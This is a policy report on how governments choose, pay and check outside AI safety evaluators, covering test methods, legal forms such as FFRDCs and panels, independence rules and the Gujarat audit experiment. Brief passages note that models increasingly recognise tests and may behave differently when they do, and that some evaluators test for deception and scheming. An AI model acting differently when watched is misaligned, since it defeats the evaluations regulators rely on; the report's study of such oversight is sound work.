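# How governments should select, fund and oversee external AI safety evaluators and advisers

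## External evaluators and advisers, and the government's part in choosing them

An external AI safety evaluator tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or checks the safety practices of the companies that build them, and reports its findings to a government department it is not part of. An external adviser recommends what a government should do about AI, and may also run tests. Non-profits, commercial firms, university centres and expert panels all do this work. The funder is the public authority that pays them and sets their terms, and the developer is the company that builds the AI system.

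Governments turned to evaluators more often in 2026. That year, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking skills. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and California's governor signed two laws on the organizations and people that evaluate AI.

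### Evaluations, audits and advice

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as an empirical assessment that aims to show what a model or system can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. In a common cybersecurity exercise, for example, the evaluator sets up a target computer system, hides a "flag" in it and tells the AI model to find the flag. Software around the model, called scaffolding, supplies it with tools and helps it recover from errors. The model may need several steps in a row to reach the flag. The attempt can be scored automatically because the model either returns the flag or fails to.

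The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) uses these tasks extensively. Its staff compare the scores with those of human experts, non-experts or other models, because a score means little without a baseline. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes other methods: sets of questions graded by software, specialists who probe a model by hand (red teaming), and studies that compare people using an AI system with people using only existing tools such as internet search. The automated tests take one to two weeks from start to report, and the most thorough work can take several weeks.

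An audit examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which shows outsiders whether the claims are accurate and whether the company meets the relevant standards. An auditor might ask who could steal the model, how the company uses unreleased systems, and who inside the company can stop a launch. An evaluation of the model alone could find that it does badly at every hacking task, but would miss that its developer guards it carelessly.

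People use these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to include the study of organisations too, and many people in the field call any outside check an "audit". Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that such vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. An official who orders "an audit" without specifying what it should cover may get a test of one model or a review of documents.

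Policy advisers recommend what a government should do. In autumn 2026 California's governor assembled an expert group to recommend whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Testing a model could not answer either question, because the answers depend on cost, law and how companies would respond, as well as on technical facts. Some bodies both test models and advise on policy. Their funders have to keep the test results separate from the policy advice, because evaluators could gain work by recommending more evaluation.

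### What a test can establish

UK AISI describes independent evaluations as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Its staff judged the science too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but they saw value in using them to check companies' claims, help developers fix weak safeguards, and warn governments of what is coming.

The caution comes largely from the difficulty of elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Better instructions, extra training or new tools can all raise a model's score. The AI Security Institute conceded that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could draw out as much as a well-motivated actor might. Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that finds the flag has shown that it can do so under those conditions, whereas a failure may reflect either a lack of skill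 or too little effort by the evaluator. However, evaluators who tune the set-up on the same tasks they later score will overstate the model's capability.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind AI safety evaluation results, including that the evaluator has thought of all the important routes to harm, that the test task is a fair stand-in for the dangerous one, and that the evaluator adequately elicited the model's capabilities. It concludes that many of these assumptions cannot yet be well justified.

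AI systems have changed a great deal since UK AISI wrote its account, before February 2025, but the evaluators interviewed in autumn 2026 for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described much the same limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to make results apply outside the test settings. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and may behave differently when they do. But Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research non-profit, counted evaluation results among the best evidence available on the safety of AI models. Both views can be right, so a government should treat a bad report as a strong reason to look further, but a clean one as weak evidence of safety.

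### The main bodies in late 2026

Three public bodies matter most. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the Cabinet Office according to its government page, studies the risks of advanced AI, tests models and develops countermeasures. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until recently, is the US Commerce Department's testing centre. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The EU AI Office has a mandate under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) notes.

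The field outside government is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR reported. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent non-profit evaluator that works with developers' unreleased models. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive or scheme against their users. Commercial firms include Accenture, a consultancy that has agreed to place evaluators inside the developer Anthropic, and UL Solutions, which has experience in product testing. University centres, such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contribute methods and policy research, and academics can also serve as evaluators.

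### Why governments go outside, and what they keep

The most obvious reason for governments to use external evaluators is a shortage of staff. Few people can test the newest models, and AI companies compete for them. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Pay rules make recruitment harder. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists government salary caps, funding restrictions and political shifts as reasons why it may be wise to keep the body that approves evaluators at a distance from the state. The same pressures affect whoever does the testing.

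Speed matters because developers often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for one model in 2026 and received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. A department that waits for the notice before recruiting staff or looking for a contractor will be too late, so an outside body has an advantage only if the department has already signed a contract with it.

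Political independence is a less certain benefit of using an outside body. Critics of CAISI's new informal reporting line to the White House fear that its findings could be altered or muted, and an outside body does not report to a minister. But if it depends on one department for its funding, it can learn to please that department without being told to.

None of these arguments rules out government testing. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditors, object only to relying entirely on the state's expertise, capacity and agility. UK AISI built one of the world's largest evaluation teams inside government, which suggests that money and priority can overcome part of the staffing problem. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* claimed that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That claim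 holds for tests that draw on secret intelligence about how real attackers work, but it is too broad, since SecureBio tests for biological risk from outside government. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as one between state testing, support for private evaluators and a mixture of the two.

Decisions based on an evaluator's findings stay with the government. Kalkar and colleagues call this principle "evidence, not verdicts", under which regulators, courts and public buyers decide what a finding means for the release or use of a system. They add that evaluators should not decide alone which risks deserve regulation. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completes half of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Whether the model is too dangerous to release depends on who would get access, what defenders would gain from using it, and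 how much risk the public should bear. The evaluator has no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear, and voters cannot remove it if it decides badly.

A minister who relied on a poor report is still accountable for the result and for the choice of the body that wrote it. A department therefore needs at least a few staff of its own who can read a technical report, see what the evaluator left untested, and say so before anyone acts on it.

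### Who pays whom

Much public argument about "independent evaluators" runs together arrangements that put the evaluator under quite different pressures.

| Arrangement | Who picks the body | Who pays | Whose displeasure the body has reason to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays | The funder | The public | The funder |
| Government designates, developers pay | Government approves a list; a developer or a fund's administrator picks from it | Developers | The developer, if it does the picking |
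| Developers choose and pay | The developer | The developer | The developer |

This section deals mainly with cases in which the government pays. One example is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which gives public money to outside bodies, though more for research than for testing or advice. The institute announced in February 2026 that the project would fund 60 research projects with £27 million from itself and its partners. A funder can set the terms, choose the questions and demand the data, but there is a risk that it will also pressure the recipients to reach the conclusions it wants.

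Designation is an official decision that a body is qualified for a defined kind of evaluation. Several US laws and bills use it, and call the approved bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Designation alone does little to make an evaluator independent. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies that the government had designated, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Ratings became less accurate as measures of risk. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to pay into a pooled fund, and having an administrator whom the developers do not control assign and pay the evaluators.

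Developers who choose their own evaluators also decide whether to have an outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, gives sound reasons for hiring outsiders, including extra expertise and independence of method, but recommends it only "where appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's safety framework left the decision to the company's judgement. The voluntary accord that six US companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A government that relies on such work has neither chosen the body that does it nor set the terms.

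Evaluators can also depend on developers for access and computing power. METR reports that it takes no money from AI companies, but it discloses that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's legislature, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to her that they are cautious because they hope the companies will give them access again. If a government pays an evaluator in full, the developer no longer funds the evaluator but still controls its access, unless the law or the contract deals with access separately.

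### The order of the job, and the evidence for doing it well

An official who takes on an external body faces a sequence of tasks, and the early ones limit what is possible later.

1. Choose the form: in-house staff, a contractor, a grant to a university, a standing centre or a panel.
2. Check independence, both from developers and from the government itself.
3. Set requirements for staff, methods and security.
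4. Select the body, by competition or otherwise.
5. Pay it, usually by milestones, which are defined stages of work that someone can check.
6. Check the work, including by back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of it to see whether the result holds.
7. Measure what changed, against the counterfactual: what would have happened without the evaluation or the advice.

Repeating a test and checking whether advice changed a policy both require preparation at the start. The contract needs to give the funder a right to the data, and the department needs to record what it intends to do before it receives the advice.

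There is little evidence on how governments can best select, fund and oversee external AI evaluators and advisers. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how an AI evaluator's legal form, funding source, staffing or conflict-of-interest rules affect the quality of its findings. Kalkar and colleagues list the effect of organisational conditions on evaluators' judgement as one of the open questions.

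Adan and colleagues compared twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten public institutes in three international testing exercises. The African projects that controlled the design of their tests were at most partly independent when others controlled the computers, the funding or the access to models. Adan and colleagues warn that this link follows partly from how they define independence, and they present it as a documented pattern, not a statistical result.

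Much of the guidance available to officials comes from fields in which governments have long used third parties to inspect, audit or assist. Those fields offer larger samples and, in some cases, experiments. Their lessons apply imperfectly to AI, because an accountant can go back to the same ledger a year later, whereas an AI system may change within weeks of a test, and the evaluator may have lost access by then.

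## Deciding who should do the work and in what legal form

A department that wants an AI system tested has to find out who can do it before choosing a contract, grant or other arrangement. A grant to a university will not work if the test depends on secrets that its staff are not allowed to see. A secure government laboratory is an expensive place to try ideas that academics could explore on a publicly available model.

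### Who can develop a test, and who should

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make this choice. The memo covers developing tests, which includes deciding what to measure, writing the questions or building the task, and setting the scoring rules. Running a finished test is a different job, but the two overlap because an evaluator who knows little about a test's design may misread its results.

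The memo compares four ways to get a test developed:

- Government staff develop it themselves. They can use classified information, keep the work secure and stay independent of AI companies, but this is costly and does little to build expertise elsewhere.
- Government staff work with contracted experts. The government gains specialist knowledge and can still oversee the work closely, at the price of more coordination.
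- Public bodies, foundations or AI companies fund third parties to work on their own. This suits experiments and lets several groups check each other's results, but the funder sees less of how they built the test.
- AI companies develop it, voluntarily or under a legal duty. They have the expertise and the models, but also an interest in tests that make their products look safe.

The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among these approaches, but the chapter that explains them lists eight, four about the risk and four about the method.

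| Criterion | What the official needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Who knows enough virology, hacking or other subject matter? |
| Sensitive information | Does the work need classified data, and who has clearance to see it? |
| Urgency | Could the harm come soon, with no adequate test available yet? |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Do the candidate's interests match the public's? |
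| Access to the model | Does the work require more access than ordinary users have? |
| Cost | Who can pay for the data, the experts and the computing power? |
| Skill in the method | Who knows how to draw out a model's abilities or study its inner workings? |
| Verifiability and documentation | Could the government tell whether someone else's test works? |

Much of the work on biological risk requires no security clearance, because a test can measure whether a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Officials can easily overestimate the need for secrecy, and they may underestimate how much access to the model evaluators need. If a company plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people will be able to retrain it for harmful purposes, so the test's designers must be able to retrain it too. Weights can also leak, so the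 memo advises treating some closed models as if the company planned to publish their weights.

An official choosing who should develop a test first rules out every candidate that lacks the skills, clearance, access or money for it. The official then asks which of the remaining candidates would produce a working test fastest, and which are independent enough given how important it is to prevent the harm being tested for. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, the official also asks whether and how soon the government would notice if that candidate's test did not work. An AI company might therefore be an acceptable choice if outsiders can easily verify its test, but a poor choice otherwise.

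Thurnherr and colleagues do not weight their criteria and say the criteria are not a detailed algorithm, so two careful officials could sort the same test differently. Some of them work for UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio. These organisations could gain from the memo's advice to spend public money on a larger market for evaluations. The list of questions is still useful to an official who discounts that advice.

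### When the state should test for itself

The memo builds on a study by Stein and colleagues of who designs audits, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine industries. Eight of the cases come from the United States, and the ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

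The difference, they argue, lies mainly in what they call criticality. An audit is critical when a failure could badly harm outsiders, when people do not understand the risk well, when checking a company's claims is costly, and when the auditor has to see sensitive information. Their advice follows from this in three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If it is critical, use a public body or an auditor that the public body appoints. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
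2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large number of audits favours private firms, because a public body cannot carry out every one.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

Applied to AI, this puts public bodies directly in charge of testing for critical risks when the tests involve secrets or access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a company's management and much of its security, and run standard question sets. A public body would set quality standards and penalise auditors that fail to meet them.

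This study is better evidence of what governments do than of what works. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits were effective, and they assume that a regime works well when the auditor suits the risk. Some of their measures are crude, such as using the number of Google News results to gauge public concern. They estimate that direct public testing of AI would take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the US, but they call the figure a rough first approximation and scaled it to an industry worth $25 billion in 2024.

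### Two tasks sorted

Suppose a department wants to know whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The test may draw on classified information, which would rule out most outside bodies. Its designers also need nearly full access to the model. Government weapons experts already have the necessary knowledge and clearance, and no commercial interest in the result. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should develop this test themselves, and Stein and colleagues' reasoning supports the same conclusion.

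Stein and colleagues suggest that such a team might also include senior people from the developer and outside experts appointed by the government. The developer's staff know the model best, but their employer gains from a reassuring result. They can explain how the model works and help the team use it, but should have no part in the scoring.

The answer is different if the question is whether the model helps people use published knowledge for the same purpose. A suitable test compares people who have the model with people who don't. It requires biologists, but little access to the model's internals and probably no secret information. The memo recommends funding several third parties to do this work, and possibly also requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. A department can therefore often split a sensitive subject, keeping the secret part in-house and paying outsiders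 to do the rest.

The memo's criteria point to grants for research on better test methods. The researchers seldom need secrets, and many of the people with the right skills work outside government. They can develop a method on models whose weights are public and then transfer it to closed ones, as Stein and colleagues recommend to evaluators. Other groups can repeat published work, which makes it easier to verify. Nobody can be sure in advance which ideas will succeed, so a funder does better to spread the money over several groups than to order one method from one supplier. UK AISI's Alignment Project follows this pattern, with 60 research projects. But grants give the funder less control over quality, and it needs staff who can recognise when a promising method has failed.

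### What each legal form allows

| Form | What the funder controls | How long it lasts and how it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The task, the deadline and the reports | Until the body delivers the work, or earlier under the termination terms |
| Grant | The purpose and the choice of recipient, who then runs the work | Until the end of the project |
| Cooperative agreement | As with a grant, but the funder's staff take a substantial part in the work | Until the end of the agreed period |
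| FFRDC | The mission, the funding and the rules on outside work | Up to five years at a time; the sponsor then renews it, transfers it or phases it out |
| State university centre | The state's share of the money and the terms attached to it | Often no fixed end; it shrinks or closes if the money stops |
| Standing expert panel | The choice of members and much of the agenda | Members serve fixed terms; the panel lasts as long as its legal basis |
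| Designation | The entry criteria and the list of approved bodies | Until the approval expires or the government withdraws it |

US rules separate contracts from grants by purpose. Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers government purchases of research, was rewritten in *FAR Overhaul* and allows contracts only when the main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. Grants and cooperative agreements are for supporting research that serves another public purpose. A department that needs a report on one model before a decision next month should sign a contract, because it needs a right to the report and a delivery date. With a grant, it might get interesting research too late. For open-ended research, a detailed contract would require the researchers to promise results that nobody can yet predict.

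Cooperative agreements suit work in which the government has expertise to contribute. The United States uses them for the centres that assist small manufacturers. For AI, such an agreement could let government testers and university researchers develop a method together, but outsiders might then find it hard to tell whose judgement the findings reflect.

### The rules for federally funded research centres

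An FFRDC, or federally funded research and development centre, gives one US agency a long-term partner outside government. A university, a non-profit or a company can run it, but a company must keep it as a separate unit. The centre gets access to government staff and buildings, and to sensitive data from the government and its suppliers. In return, it must work objectively and independently in the public interest, avoid organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency.

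An agency cannot set up an FFRDC quickly. Under *FAR Overhaul*, it first has to verify that no existing source can meet its need effectively. It then has to publish a notice at least 90 days before acting (unless a law orders the centre), notify the White House science office, set cost controls, and get approval from the agency's head. It also has to ensure that the government has the expertise to judge the centre's work, so a department seeking help with AI cannot use an FFRDC to avoid hiring technical staff altogether. Defence money for a newer centre also requires a report to Congress and then a 60-day wait.

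The two sides sign a sponsoring agreement, which runs for no more than five years and can be renewed for up to five more after each review. At a minimum, the agreement or the agency's own policies have to cover:

- the centre's purpose;
- an orderly ending, including who owns the assets and who takes on the liabilities;
- the use of any money that the centre has kept in reserve;
- a ban on competing for federal contracts against bodies that are not FFRDCs, except for contracts to operate an FFRDC;
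- whether the centre may work for anyone other than its sponsor, and under what procedures and limits.

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) faces limits on competing with private firms because it has access to information that they do not. It may work for another federal agency when the private sector cannot do the work. Its parent organisation may compete freely in its other activities, so a university that runs an FFRDC can still bid for contracts that other parts of the university would carry out.

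The sponsor has to review the centre before each extension. It assesses whether the need still exists and at what level, whether other sources could meet it, and how efficiently and effectively the centre has met it, including the centre's objectivity, speed, technical knowledge and familiarity with the sponsor's needs. The sponsor also checks that management keeps costs down and that the conditions for having a centre are still met. The head of the agency then has to approve the decision to continue or stop. If the sponsor withdraws, another agency may take over; otherwise the sponsor phases the centre out.

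These rules have recently been rewritten. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) explains that agencies apply the new text through "class deviations", agency-wide departures from the old regulation, while formal rulemaking continues. The Defense Department has used the new Part 35 since 1 February 2026, and the Department of Energy issued its own version in June. Officials at other agencies should check which text applies to them.

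### The proposal to use these centres for AI

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order doesn't specify which organisations should do the technical work and provides no new money.

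The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). In its memo *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, FAS objects that the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the benchmarks and decides which models meet them, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. A wrong decision could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without safeguards.

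In FAS's proposed process, the agencies that the order names write the classified benchmarks. When a developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns it to a suitable FFRDC, and the developer gives the centre access directly. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs. For each standard, it then reports that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. It also describes its methods and the model's limitations. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

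FAS names four candidates, all with experience of AI and cybersecurity: a MITRE centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. For 15 to 30 evaluations a year, it estimates 38 to 58 staff-years of technical work, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department's centres. At that volume, the annual budget after the first year comes to about $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. FAS describes the staffing figures as hypothetical, and the department and the centres would have to provide firm costs.

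The proposal's strengths include the centres' cleared staff and secure buildings, and the department could use existing agreements instead of founding a new body. Separating the tester from the decision-maker also follows the principle that evaluators should supply evidence and leave the decision to government.

However, FAS goes too far in saying that the centres could not take money from the developers they assess. An official would have to read each centre's sponsoring agreement to find out, because the regulation leaves the rules on outside work to that agreement and defines "nonsponsor" to include organisations outside the federal government. The ban on competition also has exceptions. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* lets three of the four centres, all but MITRE's, respond to solicitations for some research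 and technology programmes.

The centres would also be much less independent of government than of industry. The Defense Department sponsors them, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA would therefore be contradicting part of the department that reviews its agreement. FAS concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would improve on the present arrangement. That seems right for technical mistakes, but an FFRDC offers weaker protection if the government wants a particular answer.

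FAS considers CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (since renamed), and rejects it partly because its budget is too small. But the proposed running costs are two to five times CAISI's $10 million a year, so the same money could greatly enlarge CAISI. The better argument for FFRDCs is that they already do highly classified work. That argument doesn't apply to tests that need no secrets, and for those the choice should be reconsidered. FAS also acknowledges the federal audit office's concerns about FFRDCs, including weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and work that drifts beyond a centre's mission. It replies that these problems do little to reduce technical capacity, but an official choosing a legal form still has to deal with them because the department remains responsible for oversight.

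### A university centre with no special access

New York has chosen a state university, Binghamton, to test advanced AI systems, study their risks and give evidence to public officials. Governor Kathy Hochul launched the university's New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research in November 2026. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* described it as the first state-run AI testing programme in the United States. More than 80 scientists from the state will contribute. Their tests will examine, among other things, whether people can manipulate an AI system and whether it compromises privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

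The centre began in January 2026 with $30 million from private donors and $25 million from the state university system. EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* identifies the lead donor as Tom Secunda, co-founder of Bloomberg LP. He also chairs the board of Empire AI, the public-private consortium that will supply the computing power. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) puts Empire AI's funding at about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment. Its interim directors come from Cornell Tech and Columbia University.

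This arrangement lets the centre draw on several universities and gives it money that does not depend on a single annual budget. It also means that the state is only one of the parties with influence, so officials who rely on the centre's findings should know what the donors, the consortium and the governor can each decide.

The centre's main weakness is that, according to Engadget, it can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. The state's RAISE Act will help from 1 January 2027, when it starts requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue transparency reports and disclose any critical safety incident within 72 hours. But it will not give the researchers access to unreleased models, so they may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after its release, and they will struggle to check companies' claims about their internal safeguards. On the other hand,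 researchers who use only public information have no privileged access to lose if they publish something critical. The university's research skills cannot make up for the lack of access, so a state that wants earlier warnings would have to obtain that access by law or by agreement.

### Panels and designated evaluators

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a standing scientific panel of independent experts, and Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets out how it works. The European Commission selects members for their up-to-date expertise and independence from AI developers. It decides how many to appoint after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and must ensure fair gender and geographical representation. Panel members can alert the EU AI Office to serious risks from a model and advise it on methods. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts,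 including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Panels are good at judging evidence and noticing what others have missed, but they are less suited to weeks of continuous testing because their members usually have other jobs. The AI Office has therefore also put technical work on AI safety out to tender, which gives it contractors who must deliver a defined product.

Designation moves more of the work outside government. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in one chamber and 52 to 5 in the other, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*. The bill requires AI developers to publish annual safety plans and undergo independent audits focused on catastrophic risks. Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, called its requirement for yearly third-party audits the first of its kind. This kind of requirement creates immediate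 demand for auditors, whether or not enough competent ones exist, so the criteria for approving them matter a great deal.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that accreditation could include a review of an evaluator's internal governance and proof that the evaluator meets certain standards. They want governments to explain publicly how a body can qualify, which would also help new evaluators enter the field. But the standards are hard to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise, and that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to build. A government can check an applicant's staff, security and sources of income more easily than the accuracy of its future findings.

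An earlier US scheme shows the problem with vague criteria. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up in 2021, never published clear rules for membership. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee told it to explain how others could join. FAS wants published criteria for the "trusted partners" under the executive order, including adequate security and a duty to log how they use the models. It also wants periodic checks that each partner still qualifies. Designated evaluators need at least the same checks, because a small evaluator can lose much of its competence when a few specialists leave.

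## Checking independence from AI developers

Kalkar and colleagues report that SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, requires an organisation to demonstrate its independence to become a designated evaluator. Officials can check an applicant's expertise against its staff's qualifications and past work. Independence is harder to check, because every applicant will claim it. An evaluator is independent if it can choose its methods and report its findings without gaining or losing from what it finds. Officials therefore have to look for ways a developer could reward a favourable report or punish a critical one.

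### Five checks

| What to check | What to ask the evaluator for | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Income from developers | Income by payer for the last three years, including free computing power | No figure; only "significant" ties are ruled out |
| Shares in developers | A declaration from each member of the team, covering close family | No direct shares in the company under evaluation |
| Advice sold to the developer | A list of all other contracts with that company | None may be sold |
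| Dependence on access | The access agreement, including who can end it and why | No figure |
| Control of the final text | The clauses on review, redaction and publication | The evaluator decides, apart from narrow redactions |

Many of these rules come from evaluators themselves. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announces the launch of the Forum, a network of leading evaluation organisations, and plans for a new standard for independent evaluations. The Forum's standard is called AEF-1. In 2026 the Forum also set minimum conditions for assessments inside developers' offices, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adopts. Under these conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess, and refuse any payment or other reward that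 depends on the result.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and standardising the terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, who would have to follow such rules. Their experience makes the rules practical, but they also have a reason to prefer rules that their own organisations can already meet.

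**Income.** Neither group has justified a numerical limit on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer. The Forum uses the word "significant" and leaves whoever applies the rule to decide what that means, while Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A simple percentage could also mislead. A small non-profit might earn 30% of its income from one developer, while a large consultancy earns less than 1% from it but hopes to win much more. Officials could more usefully ask whether the evaluator could keep its staff for a year if the developer stopped paying tomorrow.

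A ban on payment that depends on the findings needs no threshold, because any amount creates a bias. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from earning more for finding more failures, since that would reward exaggeration.

**Shares.** Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its shares. Kalkar and colleagues endorse the rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover shares under its general duty to disclose financial relationships. The proposed rule does not cover shares that someone holds through an investment fund, or shares in a developer that the evaluating organisation itself owns, so the official should ask about both.

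An evaluator that sells a developer advice on its safeguards may later have to judge whether that advice worked. It may also go easy on the developer to protect a larger consulting contract. For these reasons, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues conclude that AI evaluators should not sell fixes or advice to the companies they evaluate. Their rule is stricter than the Forum's condition on commercial ties or the disclosure that Brundage and colleagues want. It is easy to check, but it could prevent a big consultancy from evaluating many of its clients.

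**Access.** Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to match the scope of the audit and the level of confidence that readers need. An official can read the access agreement to find out what happens after an unwelcome report, though the adequacy of access can't be reduced to a number. If the developer can end the arrangement at will, the evaluator has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer, even if it receives no money. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers should grant evaluators' requests for further access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should share with the evaluator.

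The Forum's condition that evaluators have full editorial control over the final text still allows developers to comment. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would also let developers remove sensitive information, narrowly defined, and have the evaluator tell readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. A contract clause that requires the developer's approval without stating the grounds for refusing it is a warning sign.

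### The Gujarat experiment

These rules are based on the assumption that evaluators report more honestly when the company they evaluate has less power over them. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state already required many industrial plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose an auditor approved by the pollution regulator and paid the fee.

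The economists worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants in the areas of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
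3. Independent technical staff carried out back-checks, returning to a random selection of plants to repeat the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate when compared with the back-checks.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the false reports came more from the old system than from a few dishonest auditors.

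Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others (a standard deviation measures how widely plants' readings vary). This modest average effect came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. More honest reports therefore led to cleaner air and water, at least where a regulator was ready to act on them.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system caused the improvement, because random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the back-checks all began together. Bonuses for accuracy began a year later, but comparing the two years does not isolate their effect, because by then the auditors had learned that someone really would repeat their measurements. A government that sets up a central fund for AI evaluators without back-checks would be copying only part of what the experiment tested,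 and might leave out the part that caused the improvement.

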